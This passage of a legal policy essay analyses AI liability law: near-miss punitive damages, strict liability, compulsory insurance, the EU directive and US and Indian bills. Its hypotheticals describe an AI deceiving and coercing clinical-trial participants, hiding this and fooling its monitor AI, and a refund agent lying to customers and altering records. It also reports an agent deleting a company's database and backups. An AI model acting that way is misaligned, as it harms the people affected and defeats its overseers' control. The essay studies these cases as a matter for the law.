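Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model, without precautions, has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected loss |
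|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society, since it costs $200 million and prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than its $5 billion. Adding the cost of each programme to the company's expected loss gives $60 million for the basic one, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one, so a company that cares only about money will choose the basic programme.

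Ramakrishnan uses this problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. Under strict liability, the company loses everything after a disaster however careful it was, whereas under negligence, extra care might persuade a jury to excuse it. On his figures, the argument holds for the advanced programme. If a jury would excuse a company that had adopted it, the company would pay $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, which is better than $60 million for the basic one. But the argument fails for the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million. The company expects to lose only $100 million if it takes no precautions, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to spend twice that.

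### Abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's proposal still begins with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks this describes training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals. He accepts that courts are unlikely to agree soon, because they would first have to be convinced that AI is that dangerous.

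Ramakrishnan sees several obstacles to holding AI developers liable under this rule. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A gun shop, for example, isn't strictly liable when a customer shoots someone. A developer whose model helps a terrorist is in much the same position, though the comparison is weaker if the model causes the harm without human instruction. As more companies learn to build powerful models, the models may also become too common for the rule to cover.

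It is also hard to say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies. A model that finds security flaws in complicated software is a less clear case, because defenders need the same ability. Ramakrishnan argues that a court could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, as it already does in negligence cases.

A legislature can settle the legal question by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states written by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, declares the development, training and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims could collect the whole award from any developer that had contributed to the model. But the bill omits the punitive damages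 and compulsory insurance that Weil also proposes, so a developer would still have little reason to worry about losses larger than those that would bankrupt it.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

In a 2024 letter about a California bill, the AI company Anthropic supported making developers share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil replied that best practice might not be good enough, and that nobody would be able to pay after a large enough catastrophe. He wants courts to make companies pay earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

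His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and fools the less capable AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

The harm is limited, but the people who deployed the system couldn't have been confident beforehand that it would be. They presumably thought the system would follow their wishes, or they wouldn't have used it. A system equally willing to deceive people, but with more ambitious goals, might have behaved well until it had a chance to do much greater damage.

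Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The company would owe $2.01 billion in total, a large sum but one that a big developer or its insurer could pay.

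The $2 billion award is the right amount only if the company could expect a case like this to come up. If there had been a 10% chance of one, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, *S*:

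*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm to be expected from the company's conduct. *C*ₜ is smaller when such harm is unlikely, so the award grows when warning cases are rare.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the injury would halve the risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
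- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, each participant suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm and the two *E* values are equal, so the formula gives each of them $2 billion × 1/100 × 1 = $20 million. They might not keep all of it, because *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) also discusses paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

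### Recklessness and the 200-to-1 ratio

American courts would be very unlikely to approve this award today. They require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove either in AI cases. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about plaintiffs' chances in the worst cases. He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended the release of a dangerous model by arguing that it had no way to reduce the risk. But Weil wants punitive damages to be available even against a company that took reasonable care.

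Weil argues that punitive damages should make up for cases in which a company never pays. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in the 1990s, but courts didn't adopt it. Weil doesn't expect more success with judges, so he looks mainly to legislatures. He acknowledges that when legislatures change tort law, they usually make it harder to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would do that for "critical harms". A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for such harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

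The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that awarding $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages violated due process. It indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the company would pay $90 million in punitive damages, or $900,000 to each participant, for creating a $2 billion risk.

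The limit isn't absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits how far *TXO* can help in near-miss cases. The Court explained there that the relevant potential harm is harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring other people. Almost all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit.

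Weil suggests that a statute might reduce the constitutional problem by warning companies that they could face such awards. Fair warning is one of the Court's concerns, but it doesn't answer the objection about harm to other people. That objection may be the hardest legal obstacle to his proposal, because neither a state court nor a legislature can remove it.

### Uncertain estimates

Nobody can measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire, so Weil suggests listing the ways a system could cause one and testing for each. If evaluators thought there was a 2% chance that a system could carry out a certain attack and a 10% chance that it would do so if it could, the risk from that attack would be 0.2%. Adding up the risks from the listed attacks gives a minimum figure, since the list will be incomplete.

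Small changes in these guesses can greatly change the damages. If the company's expert put the risk in the clinical trial at 0.002% instead of 0.2%, each participant's punitive damages would fall from $20 million to $200,000. Existing wrongful death law could also distort the estimate. In almost every state, relatives can claim for their own losses from a death, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, this rule would put the damages for a sudden and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doesn't expect courts to apply it that literally, but would like legislatures to change it.

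His main reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury has more evidence for that estimate than a regulator does. He also argues that juries' estimates don't have to be precise, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

The first point is fair, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can often manage with a rough idea of which systems are most dangerous. The second is more doubtful. Weil wants jurors to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company trained or deployed the system. That is difficult for people who have spent weeks hearing about the victims, so their errors may well be mostly overestimates.

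An award that is far too high could also make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing bankruptcy may gamble on a risky new product, since it has little left to lose and needs money quickly.

### When warnings are rare or disappear

Near-miss damages also depend on how dangerous systems fail. If they usually fail in small ways first, courts will have many chances to charge for the larger risk, but they will have none if a system behaves well until it causes a catastrophe.

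Weil explains that if there are 1,000 warning cases for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the maximum insurable loss. With only ten warning cases, they can cover up to ten times that loss. If the maximum insurable loss is $10 billion, the limit falls from $10 trillion to $100 billion, a tenth of the $1 trillion catastrophe in his example.

He replies that the cases don't have to happen. If a statute has set out the rule, a company that thinks a warning case is likely will try to prevent it, and may succeed. He also expects some dangerous systems to fail early because they have narrow goals or try something they aren't yet capable of. For instance, a system might scam people online to build up resources until its operators shut it down. But he concedes that if companies can be confident that warning cases are unlikely, his proposal won't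 deter them enough, and governments may need to approve systems before release.

Companies might also learn to prevent the small failures without making their systems any safer. The developer in the clinical trial could add a filter that catches dishonest recruitment messages but leave the system just as likely to deceive people in other ways.

Weil designed the formula partly to deal with this. Suppose the filter halves the number of victims in the trial from 100 to 50. Compensatory damages fall from $10 million to $5 million. But the risk of disaster is still $2 billion, so each remaining victim's punitive award doubles to $40 million and the total doesn't change. The company can reduce its punitive damages only by reducing that risk. Weil admits one exception: a company that prevents every compensable injury pays nothing. This is a serious gap, because his proposal most needs to cover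 systems that never cause small injuries but might still cause a catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear cap

Weil would therefore also require developers to have liability insurance before they train or deploy potentially dangerous systems. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover accordingly. The developer could go ahead only if it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy, or raised enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. Unlike punitive damages, the requirement would cost a company money even if no warning case ever came up.

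Insurance would also set the point at which punitive damages begin. Weil suggests starting with a low limit on what counts as insurable. If a company then proved that it could buy a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to $100 billion, and only larger harms would count toward punitive damages.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires US nuclear plant operators to buy liability insurance and makes it easier for accident victims to recover damages. In return, it caps what the industry owes, at roughly $16 billion per accident in 2024. Most of that would come from payments shared among all the country's reactor operators. Unless Congress provides more, victims bear any loss above the cap.

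Weil thinks the nuclear industry's liability cap would be a bad model for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require them to do it, so the cap does little harm. But nobody knows how to make an extremely capable AI system safe, and he wants developers to worry about the disasters that a cap would let them ignore. In his view, capped liability makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims.

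Compensation is still a good reason to consider a liability cap paired with a shared fund. A developer with $5 billion in assets is already capped in practice, because it can pay only about that much before going bankrupt. After a $200 billion disaster, victims would be better off with a shared $16 billion fund than with a claim against that developer alone. Near-miss damages would do more to prevent the disaster but would leave no extra money for its victims, since earlier plaintiffs would already have received it.

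### How little the design adds for everyday harms

A liability cap like those for nuclear accidents wouldn't limit the roofing contractor's claim, because the job he lost was worth $12,000. Compulsory insurance might help him if the company that ran the chatbot had no money, but only if the policy covered defamation as well as disasters.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers only physical harm of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. If a tiger bites a visitor, the owner is strictly liable, but a visitor who slips on the owner's wet floor has to prove carelessness. The rule wouldn't help a roofer whom an AI system falsely accuses of fraud, because false accusations aren't what makes advanced AI abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to remain necessary for the vast range of more ordinary injuries, even if a legislature adopts strict liability.

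Punitive damages wouldn't help the contractor either. Suppose the developer from the clinical trial also runs the chatbot. Better fact-checking would have saved the contractor's job but done nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so his *E*ₚ is zero. The formula therefore awards him no punitive damages, even though the same company owes the trial participants $2 billion. The 56-year-old applicant would get the same result, since software that gives older people low scores because of biased data is seldom a sign of a coming disaster.

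On AXRP, Weil mentioned another reason for punitive damages that fits everyday harms much better. Many victims never find out who harmed them or don't think it worthwhile to sue. As with the retailer's chatbot, a larger award could make up for the victims who recover nothing, but Weil's formula measures only the risk of catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's bill excludes most everyday harms more directly, by setting a minimum size. It applies to

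- 100 or more deaths;
- serious injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage; or
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A developer's models can reach the first three thresholds through many separate incidents over twelve months. So the pastor who nearly died after following ChatGPT's advice might be covered if at least 499 other people suffered serious injuries or illnesses from OpenAI's models within the same year. The contractor could never be covered, because lost income isn't damage to property. That would be true even if chatbots cost 100,000 contractors $12,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion.

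Elections are a less clear case. The federal government has treated election systems as critical infrastructure since 2017, so an AI attack that disabled a state's voter registration system might count. A fake phone message about the election date probably wouldn't, because the polling stations and voting machines would still work.

The bill expressly preserves existing claims, so it wouldn't make the contractor or the applicant worse off. But it wouldn't give them or the airline traveller the help it would give victims of a catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, objects that victims can't prove fault when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory, and that companies use contracts to avoid responsibility. Both complaints apply equally to small claims, but the bill removes the need to prove fault,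 and overrides arbitration clauses and liability waivers, only for catastrophic harm.

### A small deception that reveals a dangerous system

Near-miss damages could make a large difference to an everyday case if the system had deceived someone instead of making a mistake. Suppose an airline tells an AI agent to reduce the cost of refunds. The agent has the correct refund rules but tells 1,000 travellers that they are owed nothing, then alters its records so that the airline's staff won't notice. Each traveller loses $600, the same as if a chatbot had got the rule wrong. But this case is much closer to the clinical trial, because the agent misled customers to achieve its goal and hid what it had done from the people in charge.

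If a jury found that deploying the agent had created a one-in-20,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $50 million. Each traveller would get $50,000 in punitive damages on top of the $600, which would make a claim otherwise too small to attract a lawyer valuable. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is about 83 to 1, but the Supreme Court has left room for higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss.

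The travellers would first have to discover the deception. They can see only a wrong answer, which looks the same whether the agent made a mistake or deceived them. To tell the difference, an expert would need the agent's instructions and internal records, and few people would pay for that investigation when only $600 is at stake. The airline or the developer would also have a strong reason to settle quietly with the first traveller who asked for those records.

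Punitive damages also require a valid claim. The travellers have a reasonable one against the airline, but the developer that trained the agent may owe them no duty, because their loss is purely economic. The wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes would help them, since the agent's conduct would be fraud if a person did it. He cites in support *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who had cheated them. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that the employee was likely to commit fraud. A developer would be in a similar position if its tests had shown the agent deceiving people before the airline used it.

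## Which harms new liability statutes count

The developer of the refund agent may owe the travellers nothing because they lost only money. A legislature could remove that obstacle by listing financial loss among the harms a developer must pay for. The European Union has a new liability law with its own list of harms, and members of the US Congress have proposed several others. These texts differ on which losses count, who may sue, what a claimant must prove and whether she keeps her existing claims.

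### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace a 1985 law written mainly for physical goods. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A chatbot released in 2025 falls under the old rules. But if an update or continued learning changes it substantially, for example by creating a risk the company had not assessed, the directive treats the changed version as newly marketed.

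Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product. A free chatbot counts under the directive if a company supplies it commercially. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it comes from outside any commercial activity.

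Whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers is harder to settle, because its preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's highest court ruled similarly under the old law in *VI v. Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, a result close to the American ruling on the mushroom guide.

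OpenAI could rely on this reasoning if the pastor with the blood clots sued in Europe. He would answer that a chatbot's function is to compose answers, so one that reassures a seriously ill man is badly designed software. His argument seems stronger, since the advice in a newspaper article doesn't change the paper and ink it is printed with. European courts will have to decide the question under the new law.

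The directive recognizes only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself or property used only for work; and
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally.

A user who develops depression because of a companion chatbot could claim compensation if a doctor diagnosed it, but ordinary distress is not enough. Someone whose photo app destroys her family pictures could claim the cost of restoring them, unless she can download a backup for free. If the app leaked the pictures instead, she would have to rely on data protection law.

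A victim with one of these injuries can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as wages lost while ill. Under the preamble, pure economic loss (lost money without such an injury), privacy infringements and discrimination cannot by themselves make a company liable. The directive therefore doesn't cover the roofing contractor, the airline traveller or the 56-year-old applicant, even though software harmed all three.

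They keep their other claims, because the directive leaves contract, negligence and anti-discrimination law in place. The contractor might also use the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a violation, including non-financial harm.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The directive requires a victim to prove the defect, her damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent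 that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A victim may be unable to explain what went wrong inside the system even after the company discloses everything. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link unless the company disproves it.

Suppose the pastor sued under these rules over a version of ChatGPT released in 2027. His messages and medical records would probably make the claim plausible, so he could ask for OpenAI's tests of how the model handles emergencies. He wouldn't have to explain how the model came to recommend a recliner. The presumption might also help with the question of when the clots formed, since the preamble's examples of complex causal links include those between products and illnesses. But he would first have to show that the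 link was likely, and his two theories about the clots would still conflict.

OpenAI could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence would be weak against a claim about hallucinations, because developers have known about them for years.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

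In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped some of the people whom product liability leaves out. It covered fault-based claims against developers and deployers for any damage that national law already recognized. A rejected applicant could have used it in a country that compensates people for discrimination.

The proposal would have made her existing claim easier to prove. Hiring software is generally a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, so a court could have ordered the employer or developer to disclose evidence about it, provided she had first made a plausible case and tried to get the evidence herself. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

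The proposal would also have made it easier to link a company's fault to the system's output. Suppose a developer ignored a legal duty to check its training data for bias. The applicant can't rerun the system with better data to see whether her score improves. If the missing check was reasonably likely to have influenced her score, the court would have presumed that it did, and the developer could have tried to prove otherwise. She would still have had to show that the low score was why she didn't get the job.

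The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and it withdrew the text later that year. Under European anti-discrimination law, however, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

A rejected job applicant may struggle to get the facts she needs to support a discrimination claim. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, applied twice for a software job and was rejected both times without an interview. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's highest court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, although its refusal to tell her anything could count against it. The disclosure rule in the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive proposal would have helped someone in her position if software had done the screening.

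### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, recognizes many more harms than the EU directive. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill defines harm to include injury, property damage, "financial or reputational injury" and emotional distress. It also includes the distortion of a person's behaviour, if a reasonable person would find the distortion highly offensive.

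The contractor's lost job, the traveller's $600 and the applicant's lost wages would all count. A voter who stayed home because of the fake phone message could argue that it distorted her behaviour, but the county's loss of a trustworthy election still wouldn't count. The definition of harm doesn't mention discrimination, so the applicant would have to base her claim on her lost pay or her distress.

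To hold a developer liable, a plaintiff must also prove that one of the following caused the harm:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design;
- it failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise the developer had made; or
- the system was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it.

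The last of these is strict liability, but the words "unreasonably dangerous" could exclude some of the harms that the definition includes. American courts have applied them mostly to products that injure people or damage property, and a judge may doubt that a chatbot that misstates a refund policy is dangerous in that sense.

The traveller and the contractor might then have to prove careless design, which would normally require them to identify a reasonable alternative design. The bill relaxes this requirement in two situations. A plaintiff doesn't need an alternative if the design was manifestly unreasonable. A court may also infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if the harm is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes. A fraud conviction that a chatbot invented seems a good candidate for that inference.

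The reputational harm provision would help private people more than public figures. Robby Starbuck would probably still have to prove that Google acted with actual malice, because the First Amendment imposes that requirement and Congress can't remove it by statute.

The bill is inconsistent about who may sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant is broad enough to include a company. But the section that authorizes lawsuits names only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. Wolf River Electric, the solar company suing Google for describing a lawsuit that didn't exist, might therefore have no claim under the bill, while a contractor who works under his own name would have one.

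Under the bill, developers would bear most of the liability. A business that uses an AI system as the developer intended would generally owe nothing unless the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, in which case the business could have to pay in the developer's place. If neither was true, the traveller's airline could ask the judge to dismiss the claim against it, leaving her to pursue the software company. That request might fail if the airline owned the chatbot, because the bill defines a developer to include anyone who "owns" the system.

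If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, they may be jointly and severally liable for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is close to a contradiction, since joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole award. A court would have to decide whether each owes the whole award or only its own portion.

The bill would also make some terms of use unenforceable, including those that waive a user's rights or rule out "any forum or procedure". This wording seems aimed at arbitration clauses and bans on class actions. But the provision doesn't use the word "arbitration", and the Supreme Court has insisted that Congress be clear when it wants to override federal arbitration law. If courts enforced the provision against such terms, it would remove one of the main reasons small claims like the traveller's never reach court.

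The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could enforce stronger protections. The contractor could therefore still sue for defamation. The traveller could probably still sue her airline under state law, although the airline might argue that her claim conflicts with its protection as a deployer.

### The federal drafts of 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader draft in March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would require annual third-party bias audits and create a federal product liability claim for private plaintiffs, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). It would also end Section 230's protection for platforms. Its general duty of care is narrower. *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary from Blackburn's office, describes a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm "to users". The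 pastor used ChatGPT, but the contractor never used the chatbot that accused him, and the applicant didn't choose the software that scored her.

A House draft from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on October 7, 2026, is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and to clarify who is liable when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Targeted News Service gives the draft's full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The proposal addresses systems like the refund agent that misled travellers. A chatbot that only answers a homeowner's question about a roofer fits less obviously, because it doesn't act on anyone's behalf in the same way.

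Trahan's draft came out on the same day as a Senate framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the framework, which sets out six principles for future legislation. Under it, the federal standards agency NIST would write safety standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and an independent auditor would have to check a covered model before release. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that escape from secure testing environments.

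None of the framework's six principles mentions private lawsuits, though one calls for human oversight of "consequential AI", which might include hiring software. Safety standards could help some plaintiffs prove negligence, but generally only if the developer broke a rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. For example, a roofer defamed by a chatbot couldn't prove negligence just by showing that its developer broke a rule on containing dangerous agents.

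Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would base liability on a particular event instead of a type of loss. Their bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). It could matter a great deal to a business whose systems an agent broke into, but it would not help someone harmed by a false sentence or a biased score. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House over even this narrow form of liability.

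### Free services in India

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 is already in force and contains no special rules for AI. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, think its definitions are broad enough to cover AI developers and the businesses that use their systems. But the Act doesn't cover free services, so someone harmed by a free chatbot may have no claim, though they could have one under the EU directive. The exclusion is a serious gap because many people use chatbots without paying for them.

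The Act's product liability rules also exclude economic loss, and they cover emotional distress only if it accompanies an injury, an illness or property damage. The traveller would do better to argue that the airline's service was deficient, which is a separate kind of consumer complaint. She paid for her flight, so the airline would find it hard to call the chatbot a separate free service. Kumar and colleagues use false information about a refund policy as an example of a deficient service, but they report that no AI-related consumer cases have appeared in India's courts, so their reading is untested.

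The table compares which losses the three texts recognize. A plaintiff whose loss counts would still have to prove the rest of her claim.

| Loss | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | India's product liability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's lost job and reputation | No | Yes | No |
| The traveller's $600 | No | Yes | No, but she may have a claim for deficient service |
| The applicant's lost wages | No | Yes | No |
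| The pastor's blood clots | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the chatbot was free |
| A user's diagnosed depression, with no other injury | Yes | Yes | Probably, as an illness |
| A user's distress, with no illness or other injury | No | Yes, if serious enough | No |
| A voter's lost vote | No | Possibly, as distorted behaviour | No |

A business that loses its data may not be covered by either the EU directive or the US AI LEAD Act. In April 2026, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's entire database and its backups. Kumar and colleagues use this incident to ask who should pay. The EU directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used professionally. The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury but doesn't list companies among those who may sue. If neither applies, the company would have to rely on its contracts or ordinary tort law.

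### When federal law overrides a tort claim

A statute that recognizes few harms does little to hurt victims if they can still bring their existing claims. In the United States, federal law can preempt state claims, either because Congress expressly overrides state law or because a court finds that a claim conflicts with a federal rule.

Small differences in wording can decide whether an express preemption provision reaches tort suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter ruptured in a patient's artery during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding any "requirement" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that the duties in a negligence suit counted as requirements. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman died after falling from a boat and hitting its propeller. The federal boating statute barred a state "law or regulation" on boat safety but preserved common-law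 liability, and the Court let her husband sue over the lack of a propeller guard.

However, a savings clause doesn't always protect a claim from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The federal statute preserved common-law claims, but safety regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among restraint systems. The Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would have conflicted with that policy.

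Before her October draft, Trahan wrote a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. They released it for comment in June 2026. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For example, it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Most of Colorado's new law on automated decisions would probably survive, because it mainly concerns use.

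Ordinary tort claims would also survive because, as Hujber explains, the draft does not preempt generally applicable laws or common-law remedies. The contractor could still sue for defamation, and the pastor could still sue for negligence, even if he argued that OpenAI had trained its model carelessly.

New state liability statutes would be less secure. A developer could argue that the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm specifically regulates development by classing it as abnormally dangerous, while the bill's supporters could reply that it only decides who pays after a disaster. The institute's companion bill on product liability is probably safer because it supplements familiar state tort law, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), but developers might challenge its special rules for them on the same grounds. The draft could therefore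 discourage states from creating better claims, even if it preserves the old ones.

In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day, but the penalties wouldn't compensate victims.

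The main dispute is whether Congress should stop states from going further. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum. The Cato Institute's Londono shares Frazier's worry about a patchwork of state rules and argues that any federal framework must preempt them, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026). That argument is more persuasive for rules on how to train a model than for negligence law, which already applies to every other business in each state.

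In September 2026, Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a duty-of-care bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by September 14.

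Without the bill's text, nobody can tell whether "state AI laws" would include tort claims against AI developers. If the bill barred any state "requirement" for advanced models, companies would cite *Riegel* and argue that it also barred negligence suits. A duty to prevent catastrophes would do little to make up for the pastor losing his existing claim. Clear language preserving common-law claims would remove most of that danger.

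A conflict like the one in *Geier* could still arise if the government reviewed a model and allowed its release. The developer might then argue that a jury could no longer find the design unsafe. That argument would be strong if the case concerned a risk that officials had weighed and accepted. It would be much weaker in a case about everyday harms, since a review of whether a model can help make a biological weapon doesn't measure how often it invents criminal convictions.

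**Two bills take a more definite position.** Blackburn's draft would preempt some state AI rules but let states offer greater protection. Its savings clause may leave substantial room for general state law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The RISE Act of 2025 would instead remove some tort claims by protecting qualifying developers when a professional, such as a doctor, makes an error while using their AI product for a client. The bill's text on Congress.wiki keeps claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. A patient could still sue the doctor, but a doctor who reasonably relied on the tool might not be negligent, in which case the patient could recover nothing. The bill wouldn't affect the pastor's claim because he consulted ChatGPT himself.

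Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

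## Design choices that would bring everyday harms in

A legislature could write a liability law for catastrophes that also helps the contractor, the traveller, the applicant and the voters, but it would have to add provisions for them. Those provisions would have to specify which losses count, what a victim must prove, and who pays when several people are at fault.

### Which losses to count

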